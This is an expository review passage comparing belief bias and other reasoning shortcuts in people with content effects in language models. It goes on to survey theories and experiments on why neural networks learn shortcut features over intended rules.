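If nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, although that is hard to believe. The same premises do not prove the believable conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. Yet students accepted the invalid, believable argument more often than the valid, unbelievable one. Logic still affected their answers, since they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But believability raised acceptance by 61 percentage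 points for invalid arguments and by 33 for valid ones.

Evans and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the bias. People often misread "All A are B" as "All B are A", but this error could not explain the bias because the premises in these arguments mean the same in either direction. Students who saw only the two premises, without the passage, showed the same bias. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. They were still right 97% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 43% of the time when it did not.

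Some students thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest where they saved effort. When they mentioned only the conclusion, they followed belief over logic about 70% of the time on the two kinds of argument where belief and logic conflict. When they reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, they followed belief in 54% of the invalid, believable cases and 30% of the valid, unbelievable ones. They reasoned in that direction in only about a quarter of the recorded attempts. The remarks are imperfect evidence, and Evans and colleagues thought that some were justifications for decisions the students had already made.

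Psychologists disagree about why belief matters more for invalid arguments. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main accounts. Under misinterpreted necessity, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises leave it open. Under selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable, which would save effort. But in the thinking-aloud data, students who started from the conclusion went on to the premises only slightly more often when the conclusion was unbelievable (31% of attempts, compared with 27%). *Necessity, possibility and belief* compares believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones. Mainly, people rejected unbelievable conclusions more often than neutral ones, for every kind of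 syllogism tested. They also accepted believable conclusions more often than neutral ones. Extra checking does not easily explain why people rejected more valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, because a valid argument should pass the check.

### Choosing the cards that the rule mentions

In the selection task that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7. A D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most of Wason's participants chose the D, but they were much more likely to choose the 3 than the 7.

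Wason thought that people were looking for cards that would confirm the rule. Later psychologists proposed matching bias, in which people choose the cards that the rule mentions. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the task for language models, describes how negation can separate the two explanations. Suppose the rule is "if there is a D on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". Someone who wants to confirm it will choose the D and the 7. Someone who matches will choose the D and the 3. This is the correct choice, because a D with a 3 would break the rule, but they can reach it without working out what each card could prove.

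People do much better when the rule is familiar. For example, suppose that only people aged at least 21 may drink alcohol, and that the four cards stand for a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Many more people then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Training in logic doesn't remove the difficulty of the abstract version. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians were right less than half the time.

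### Reading only as far as needed

People also answer questions without fully processing the words. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people said "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It depends on the two names being similar in meaning. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so Moses fits the question well enough for a quick reader to miss the substitution.

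The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues called the general idea "good-enough" comprehension. They proposed that people often settle for an interpretation that is adequate for the task at hand, instead of one that fits every detail of the grammar. Listeners sometimes take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog did the biting, because dogs usually do. The misreading of the sentence about Jerry and his violin is a similar error.

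A related experiment by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) used the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which literally means that the mother gave the daughter to the candle. Participants often understood that she gave the candle to the daughter, as if the word "to" had been left out. This is a sensible heuristic in ordinary conversation, where speakers omit words more often than they intend such an implausible meaning. It becomes a shortcut in an experiment where the literal reading is the intended one.

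### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems for their comparison because the classic ones may be in the models' training text. They kept the logic of each problem fixed and varied the content. The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Only "smaller" follows. The other two tasks were syllogisms and card selection. The card rules were realistic (travellers leaving the US must have shown a passport), arbitrary (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion) or built from nonsense words.

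The researchers tested five models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2 had learned only to predict or fill in text, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 had further training in following instructions. None wrote out any reasoning, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. They also recruited 625 people in the UK whose first language was English, and each person answered one question of each kind. People scored so low on the card task that the researchers recruited 360 more and offered them 50 pence for a correct answer, which made no significant difference.

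On the sentence completions, people and models were highly accurate, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when the conclusion was either valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on whether it followed from the premises, the pattern Evans and colleagues had found. The answers of the smaller PaLM 2 model and Chinchilla instead depended mostly on content.

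On the first two tasks, models tended to get wrong the problems that people got wrong more often, even among problems of the same type. Models also favored their top answer by a larger margin in probability on problems that people answered quickly.

In the card task, participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. Models were generally more accurate than people. Three of the five did significantly better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, and the other two showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

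However, people and models chose different wrong cards. People most often matched, choosing the two cards that the rule mentions, and sometimes chose both cards for one half of the rule. Models made these errors less often than people, but were more likely to pick the equivalent of the F card, which cannot affect the rule, together with a card for the rule's second half. This difference is less certain than the difference in accuracy because it depended partly on how the researchers turned probabilities into answers. Under a simpler scoring method, some models' errors looked more like people's. People also clicked on one card at a time and could change their minds, while models had to give both cards at once.

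### Models that reason before answering

The five models in this comparison are several generations old, but later work has extended the finding to newer models and other kinds of logic. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), content effects also appear when models apply the inference rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "and" and "or".

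*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured belief bias in 14 models. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic agreed with intuition than when it did not. The table shows the error rates for seven of them.

| Model | Wrong when logic and intuition agree | Wrong when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 18.0% | 64.8% |
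| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Written reasoning evidently does not reliably prevent belief bias. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B do, yet its accuracy fell by 28 points when logic and intuition conflicted. The gap almost vanished in the strongest models, but largely because they made so few mistakes of any kind. DeepSeek V3.1 still made mistakes more than 20 times as often when intuition favoured the wrong answer. Twelve of the 14 models showed belief bias, and the reported mean implies that the other two were on average about 11 points more accurate on the conflicting problems. Models released since then probably make even fewer errors on arguments this short, so testing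 whether the bias remains would require harder problems.

Other researchers have looked for the effect inside the models. Kim and co-workers (2025, a different team from the one that rebuilt the texture test) traced the parts of a network that carry out a syllogism. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports their finding that models learn a way of reasoning that is independent of content, but that it is entangled with knowledge of the world. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the part that processes the argument's form passes information from the premises to the conclusion, and other components that encode beliefs interfere with it.

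Both of these papers describe entries in a 2026 competition that scored each system by dividing its accuracy by a penalty that grows with its content effect. The UFAL-CUNI system uses a language model only to translate each sentence into formal logic, and a conventional theorem prover then decides whether the argument is valid. The prover receives only symbols, so the believability of the argument can't affect its result, although the translation step could still introduce errors.

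### When the correct answer is improbable text

The experiments so far started from errors that people make and tested models for them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started instead from the training of language models, which consists mostly of predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model would therefore favour probable text even in a task where probability is irrelevant.

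One task was a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja". Decoding is mechanical, and each letter can be worked out independently. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes the further advantage that the coded message can be any string, so an experimenter can easily vary how probable the right answer is.

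GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Other procedures gave similar results, including some in which the researchers varied how common the procedure was.

| Procedure | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
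| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Join letters into an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The two rows on sorting help show that a procedure's frequency matters, not just its difficulty. In a large sample of internet text, alphabetical order was mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order were mentioned about equally often, and the model sorted numbers equally well in both directions.

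Bayes' rule explains why a probable answer helps. A system that is unsure how to decode a message should combine two considerations:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{code})\;\propto\;P(\text{code}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

When a language model decodes a message, its answer depends on how well the candidate fits the coded letters and how probable it is as text. McCoy and colleagues included the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose the letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as probable in that position. Then "own" is favoured by 50 to 1. The same calculation can lead a person to mistake a half-seen mailbox in a kitchen for a loaf. A perfect decoder would rule out "own", however probable the word was, because it could not have produced those letters. Across many sentences with one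 odd word of this kind, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

The rule also predicts that a model should favor probable text more when it decodes less accurately. GPT-4 was much worse at a shift of 10, which is rare on the internet, than at a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers. Some of its answers at a shift of 10 were famous sentences that had almost nothing to do with the message, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

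Reasoning models made fewer errors but still did better on probable answers and common tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests with o1-preview, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to work through long chains of reasoning. On the cipher it scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 was almost as accurate on rare versions of common procedures as on the common versions until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word to be sorted began with the letter i, o1 did better in alphabetical than in reverse order.

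For o1, the researchers could also count the tokens the model produced before answering, and it tended to use more when the answer was improbable. It made acronyms from second letters about as accurately as from first letters (99.9% and 100%) but used far more tokens for second letters, so one task can be harder for a model than another even when its accuracy on both is nearly the same. These results date from 2024, and current models may have closed much of the gap in accuracy on such small tasks. Testing whether probability still makes a difference for them would require harder tasks or a count of tokens.

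### Whether people do the same

McCoy and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, but they expected people to show most of the same effects more weakly. People read probable sentences more easily than improbable ones, and do better on procedures they have practised than on similar new ones. But someone decoding a cipher on paper can follow the same steps for any shift and any message, without needing to know what word is coming. The researchers did predict a close match on the coded sentence about the owl, where people would probably also write "own", for the same reason that people corrected the mother and the candle.

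Belief bias is arguably the nearest human equivalent to GPT-4's cipher errors for which there are data. A syllogism's validity is as fixed as the result of a cipher, yet the plausibility of the conclusion changes how often people judge it correctly. People and models may therefore differ mainly in which tasks plausibility affects. People can follow a simple procedure letter by letter with little help from meaning, whereas GPT-4 could not do so reliably. Holding three categories in mind and working out what the premises permit takes people more effort, and they then rely on what they already know. This comparison is indirect, because the cipher results come only from models and the syllogism results come from a different kind of problem. Giving people and models the same coded sentences would test it.

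### What similar errors can show

Similar scores are weak evidence that people and language models solve problems in the same way. McCoy and colleagues note that a task often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two accurate systems will agree however they work. Tests designed around human mistakes are also biased, because they give models few opportunities to make other kinds of mistakes. For example, such tests are unlikely to check whether 30 letters are counted more reliably than 29, yet GPT-4 answered 30 in an example where the right count was 29, apparently because 30 is more common in text.

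When models and people give the same wrong answers, that is better evidence of a shared method than similar average scores. On the syllogisms, both preferred believable conclusions and tended to fail on the same items, though an awkwardly worded item might be hard for any reader, whatever their method. On the card task, content shifted the averages in the same direction for both, but their wrong choices differed. Similarly, crowd workers and BERT both made errors on HANS, but only BERT's came from accepting hypotheses that repeated the premise's words. People and models can therefore show similar content effects while choosing answers in different ways.

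These results do not show why people and language models make the same error. A model learns from text that people wrote, including their bad arguments, so it may have copied the error. The error may also have the same cause in both. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that believable conclusions are usually true in the situations people meet and in the text that models learn to predict, so relying on content would help both. Or a model may reach the same answer for a different reason, such as a general preference for probable text that has nothing to do with judging arguments. All three would produce belief bias on a syllogism test, so comparing more error rates would not distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training text and objective in controlled ways to find out which features produce the effect.

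## Theory and simulation of why networks prefer easy features

In ordinary data, a feature that is easy to extract often predicts the label well too, so it is hard to tell which property made a network use it. Researchers who study simplicity bias avoid this problem by using artificial data in which they set each property separately. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learner to adopt simple rules before, or instead of, more accurate complex ones. Some researchers also prove mathematically what training will do with such data.

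### Availability against predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data sets with two classes and two hidden numbers per example, one for the core feature and one for the potential shortcut. Each number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred above zero for one class and equally far below zero for the other. The sign of the number is therefore a guess at the class, and the feature's predictivity is the share of examples for which that guess is right. Centres 1.28 from zero give a predictivity of 90%, and centres 1.04 from zero give 85%.

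The researchers multiply each of the two numbers by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and add the results to get the network's input. They can make one feature more available than the other in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature's contribution by a constant, which represents a stronger signal or one that appears in many places. Nesting hides a feature by passing its contribution through random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo to recover the number. Neither change is meant to affect how well the feature predicts the class.

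The shortcut carries real information, so some use of it is justified. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the best possible classifier in this set-up gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a network departs from that classifier. They gave each network a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and calculated

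$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right|-\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Here *n* is 900, *ŷ* is the network's answer (1 or 0), *z<sub>s</sub>* is the shortcut and *z<sub>c</sub>* is the core feature. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

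The standard test network had eight layers and learned from 3,200 examples. When both features were 90% predictive, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

The bias also grew with the number of layers in the network when the shortcut was amplified 64 times and 85% predictive. Linear networks, in which each layer only computes weighted sums, were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, was enough to produce a bias. In the nesting experiment, both features had the same amplitude, and the networks favoured the one hidden behind fewer layers.

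The amplification result shows that a feature can be easier to learn without being simpler. The two features differ only in the size of their signal. Both have the same kind of relation to the input, and a rule that uses one is no more complicated than a rule that uses the other.

Hermann and colleagues then encoded the same two numbers in pictures, using the colour of a circle for the shortcut and the colour of a square for the core feature. The larger the circle was, the more a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, relied on its colour. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network was biased toward the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

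Networks may rely on scenery in Waterbirds because it covers a larger area than the bird or because they were first trained on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on Waterbirds from random starting values, and these networks still used the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey made them rely more on the bird. Scenery is therefore easy to use without earlier training, partly because of its area. The same changes had similar effects on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

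### Why nonlinear networks might be biased

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. Training a very wide two-layer network is almost equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, giving more weight to those that resemble it. The kernel is the measure of resemblance. The kernel that corresponds to a given network design is called the neural tangent kernel, and it describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's answer to another.

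Hermann and colleagues asked how much the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly larger. In a linear network, the change is the same for both features, however much one of them has been amplified. In a ReLU network, the kernel also contains a term that depends on the square of the similarity between inputs. This makes the network more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and distance of its class centres from zero. If two features predict the class equally well, the network is always more sensitive to the more amplified one. The class centres are about 1.04 from zero for a shortcut with 85% predictivity and 1.28 for a core feature with 90%. The shortcut would therefore need an amplification of only about 1.24 to have more influence than the core feature.

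The proof shows which feature the network prefers but gives little information about how strong the preference is. The two sensitivities are identical up to the eighth derivative and differ only at the ninth, so the effect of a small change is tiny. The proof also assumes unlimited width, replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation, and treats the spread within each class as very small, whereas in the experiments the spread was 1 and the class centres were at most 1.28 from zero. Hermann and colleagues call the bias inevitable for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but a proof under these conditions cannot support a claim that strong.

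Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of a small spread. They studied linear networks and modelled the training data as clusters. The examples that contain the shortcut form large clusters, and the exceptions form small ones. A linear network learns faster along directions that point to larger clusters. If the clusters lie in separate directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight of cluster *k*'s direction after training is

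$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k}{v+\pi_k}$$

where *π<sub>k</sub>* is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average spread (variance) within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the data and another 5%. With no spread, both directions end up with a weight of 1. With a spread of 0.5, the weights are about 0.66 and 0.09. The size of a cluster therefore matters after training only if the examples within clusters vary.

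Lim and colleagues find that linear networks favour shortcuts, whereas Hermann and colleagues find them nearly unbiased, mostly because the two groups define bias differently. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance that the training data justify. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula minimise the training loss, so a linear network that reaches them is following the statistics of its data. Its reliance on the shortcut is a problem only because the data will change. In a ReLU network, by contrast, an amplified feature gets more weight than the training data justify.

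Some researchers blamed shortcuts on the usual classification loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on confident outputs does not remove the preference for shortcuts in linear networks, because it leads to the same answers as the squared-error loss, which also favours the shortcut.

They also tried to measure availability in real images by how closely a set of labels agrees with the directions that a network's kernel learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. However, they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's answers, so the measure is not fully independent of the network behavior it is supposed to explain. In a cleaner test, they added a square patch to pictures of digits,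 and availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

### The cost of describing a rule

The experiments with amplified features all used the same number of training examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues predict in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (March 2026) that which feature a network uses depends on how many training examples it has.

They treat learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender wants to transmit the labels of *N* pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever further information the receiver needs to get every label right. A short, unreliable rule needs a lot of further information, and a long, accurate one needs little. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the rule that makes the whole message shortest:

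$$\text{total cost}=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

*L(p)* is the length of rule *p* in bits. Encoding a label takes log₂(1/*q*) bits, where *q* is the probability the rule gives that label, so a label takes 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. *D(p)* is the average number of bits per label beyond what the true probabilities would require.

In an invented example, a shortcut rule needs 200 bits to describe and 0.30 excess bits per label, while the robust rule needs 5,000 bits to describe and 0.05 excess bits per label.

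| Training labels | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 5,050 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 5,500 |
| 19,200 | 5,960 | 5,960 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 7,500 |

The preferred rule changes from the shortcut to the robust rule at 19,200 labels, because the robust rule takes 4,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label. If the shortcut were less reliable and needed 0.55 bits per label, the change would come at 9,600 labels. If the robust rule took 10,000 bits to describe, it would come at 39,200. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on other data shortens the description of the robust rule, because the network has already learned part of it. If describing the rest took only 2,000 bits, the robust rule would be preferred after 7,200 labels.

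The formula also covers cases in which more data of the same kind cannot help. If a shortcut predicts every training label, as the source of the image did in the COVID-19 data, it needs no extra bits to encode the labels, so the robust rule never gives a shorter total description. Word overlap in MultiNLI comes close to this, with only 261 exceptions in the training set. If the overlap rule needed 5 extra bits to encode each exception, a better rule would save only about 1,300 bits on the whole data set. It would therefore shorten the total description only if the rule itself took fewer than about 1,300 extra bits to describe. This rough calculation shows why a network can keep using a shortcut even when the training set is very large.

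### Measuring the length of a rule

Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it, because the length can't be read directly from the network's parameters. Using data in which only one feature carries information, they train fresh networks on more and more examples and record how many more bits per label each one needs than the fully trained network. They sum these excess bits over all the examples to estimate the rule's length, so a rule that a network learns from a few examples counts as short.

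By this measure, the length of a rule depends on the learner. Amplifying a feature would presumably shorten its rule without making the rule itself any simpler. This is a weakness for identifying which rules are simple in themselves, but an advantage for explaining shortcuts. The researchers measure each feature alone and then predict what happens when the features compete, so their measure of effort does not come from the choice they want to explain.

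They tested the prediction by training a small network to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks trained on few pictures followed the colour, while those trained on more followed the shape. The switch came at about the data set size the formula predicted, but it was gradual, whereas a learner that followed the formula exactly would switch at once. Around the switch, the networks probably used some of both features.

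### When more data lead to a worse cue

The second experiment began with networks that used the intended feature and ended with networks that did not. Marty and colleagues drew the pictures equally from two sources. In one, low digits were usually green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed, so colour alone gave no information about whether a digit was low or high. They also added a column of black and white pixels at the right edge of each picture, which showed one of 50 patterns in the first source and one of 50 different patterns in the second.

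A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and then work out the label from the colour. The researchers had flipped 15% of the labels at random before colouring the digits, so the colours matched the flipped labels. Digit shape could therefore give the right label at most 85% of the time, while pattern and colour together always gave it. Combining pattern and colour would be useless for pictures from a new source with unfamiliar patterns.

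With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the digit. With more data, they moved to the patterns. Memorising 100 patterns takes a long description, which is worthwhile only with a large data set. Suppose a third rule in the invented example takes 60,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.01 excess bits per label. Its description is 55,000 bits longer than the robust rule's, but it saves 0.04 bits per label, so it overtakes the robust rule at 1,375,000 labels. The robust rule then gives the shortest total description only between 19,200 and 1,375,000 labels.

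Simplicity bias is therefore harmful in the first experiment but useful in the second, where it delays the use of an unreliable cue. Marty and colleagues note that limiting the training data can act as a safeguard. That safeguard would be hard to apply because a developer would have to know both ends of the range, and someone who knew the unreliable cue that well could probably remove it.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across variations in the reliability and complexity of the features. This is strong support, but it comes from one small type of network and very simple pictures. The method requires training many networks from scratch for each feature, which limits its use on larger networks. It also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, while features in photographs overlap.

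### A shortcut learned before an XOR rule

The description-length account predicts which rule a network ends up with, but not how gradient descent gets there. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) follows the training steps for one small problem.

Every input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a small share of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to combine them, but it can use the third number by itself.

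The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of new examples for each step. Its weights start small and random, so the first steps depend mostly on how strongly each input number correlates with the label. If the third number matches the label in all but 10% of examples, the product of the two averages 0.8. For the first and second numbers, the average is 0.

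LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training then goes through several phases. In a very short first phase, the weights on the third number take on useful signs. They then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start much smaller, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. In the last and longest phase, the network already classifies the ordinary examples correctly by a wide margin. These examples produce very small corrections, so the weights on the third number grow more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

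By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third number matches the label and 0% on the exceptions. About this many examples are enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR when there is no spurious feature, so the shortcut prevented the network from learning the intended rule.

The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. If they remain a fixed share of the data, the evidence is limited to simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the spurious weights grew, then shrank, and several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The network split into one group of units that still used the spurious feature and another that used XOR.

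The idealised analysis also gives the time the XOR weights take to overtake the spurious ones. If the XOR weights start at 0.01, they take nearly five times as long when 1% of examples are exceptions as when 10% are. This agrees qualitatively with Waterbirds, where the network used almost only the scenery at first but did better on the exceptions later. The comparison is loose because that network was much deeper and had already been trained on other images.

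### Weight decay and abandoning a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, also published in March, propose a different reason why a network might leave a shortcut. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. The researchers assume that a shortcut needs larger parameters than the intended rule, because it puts great weight on a few strong signals. Weight decay would then slowly push the network from the shortcut to the intended rule. The predicted delay is proportional to

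$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{intended}}}$$

where *η* is the size of the training steps, *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, and *V* is the sum of the squared parameters under each rule. Weak decay should leave the network with the shortcut, moderate decay should make it switch late, and strong decay should prevent it from learning much at all.

Truong and Truong's theory is inconsistent on its central assumption. They define shortcuts as having the larger parameters, but argue that networks reach shortcuts first because shortcuts have the smaller ones.

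Their test results are also mixed. They added coloured borders to small photographs in ten categories, with the border matching the category 95% of the time in most experiments, then measured accuracy on photographs without borders. For a small network, accuracy was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay, so moderate decay did not help. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation, a step that rescales signals between layers, accuracy was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% respectively. This fits the prediction better but comes from single training runs. The delay did not vary with weight decay as the formula predicts, and on Waterbirds no amount of weight decay raised accuracy on the worst-performing group above about 9%.

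The clearest result is that accuracy without borders fell as the border became a more reliable shortcut. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border had matched the category 50% of the time, 58.5% when it had matched 95% of the time, and 10.2%, about the same as guessing, when it had always matched. The description-length account predicts this last result without referring to parameter size, because a better rule cannot shorten the description any further when the shortcut is perfect.

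### Assumptions and costs

These accounts use different meanings of an easy feature and describe different costs.

| Account | What makes a feature easy | Main assumptions | Cost described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues (kernel argument) | A large signal in the input | Two very wide layers, little variation within a class | Extracting a feature during learning |
| Lim and colleagues | Many training examples share it | A linear network and clustered data | Learning steps |
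| Marty and colleagues | The rule has a short description | A learner that minimises total description length | Length of the rule, estimated from the examples needed |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | It agrees with the label without being combined with anything | Two layers and almost no exceptions | Learning steps |
| Truong and Truong | Training reaches it first | Shortcuts need larger parameters, and training uses weight decay | Learning steps before the network leaves the shortcut |

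The accounts also disagree about what would make a network change its rule. Marty and colleagues predict that more data would, as long as the better rule saves something on each label. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the change comes from the exceptions, which keep producing errors after the network has learned the rest, and no weight decay is needed. Truong and Truong attribute the change to weight decay. Training the same network with and without weight decay, on data with the same share of exceptions, would help test the last two accounts against each other. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in all their experiments with lists of numbers, so it is unknown whether more data would have reduced the bias toward amplified features.

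None of the accounts easily explains why BERT models with the same design and training data learned different rules when only the random seed changed. Under the description-length account, two rules may have had nearly the same total description length, so the seed determined which one a model learned, but Marty and colleagues did not test this.

### The constant cost of a feedforward pass

All of these costs arise during training, and none is a cost of answering. The arithmetic of a single answer shows why.

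In a feedforward pass, an input goes through the layers once, and each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights and adds up the results. The number of multiplications depends on the sizes of the layers. The digit network of Marty and colleagues takes in 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels) and has two hidden layers of 256 units, so one pass takes about 852,000 multiplications whether the network uses the colour, the digit or the patterns at the edge. The weights on an ignored feature may be close to zero, but a standard program still multiplies by them.

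A short rule does not save memory either, because the digit network stores about 850,000 parameters whichever rule they encode. The 200 bits of the invented shortcut measure how much a learner has to find out from the data, not the size of the finished network.

Shortcuts in image networks do not seem to be confined to the first few layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied four kinds of image network. They trained some blocks of layers on data with a spurious feature and the remaining blocks on data without one, then measured how much each block contributed to the errors on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mostly contributed by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers by losing information about the core feature. The researchers did not test whether a network relying on a shortcut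 could stop its computation early, so this is only indirect evidence about how much computation a shortcut needs, but nothing in the results suggests that the later layers go unused.

The resource-rational objective penalizes computation, but a fixed feedforward network uses the same amount of computation whichever rule it applies. The penalty therefore does not change which rule is best, and the objective does not favor a shortcut over a more accurate rule.

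## Teaching people and networks the same new categories

A learner may prefer one feature because of its past experience or because that feature is easier for it to use. These causes are hard to separate with familiar material, such as photographs of cats or English sentences, because people and networks have had different experience with it. Some experimenters therefore invent new categories, teach them to people and networks from the same kind of examples, and control how reliably each feature predicts the label.

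### Objects made of coloured patches

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, built objects from 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed four short bars and one long one, each horizontal or vertical. The arrangement of the bars defined the object's shape, and each of the five categories had a different shape. The number, size, colour and position of the patches varied from picture to picture. The object could also appear anywhere on the background in one of four orientations, so memorising a particular picture was not enough to learn a category.

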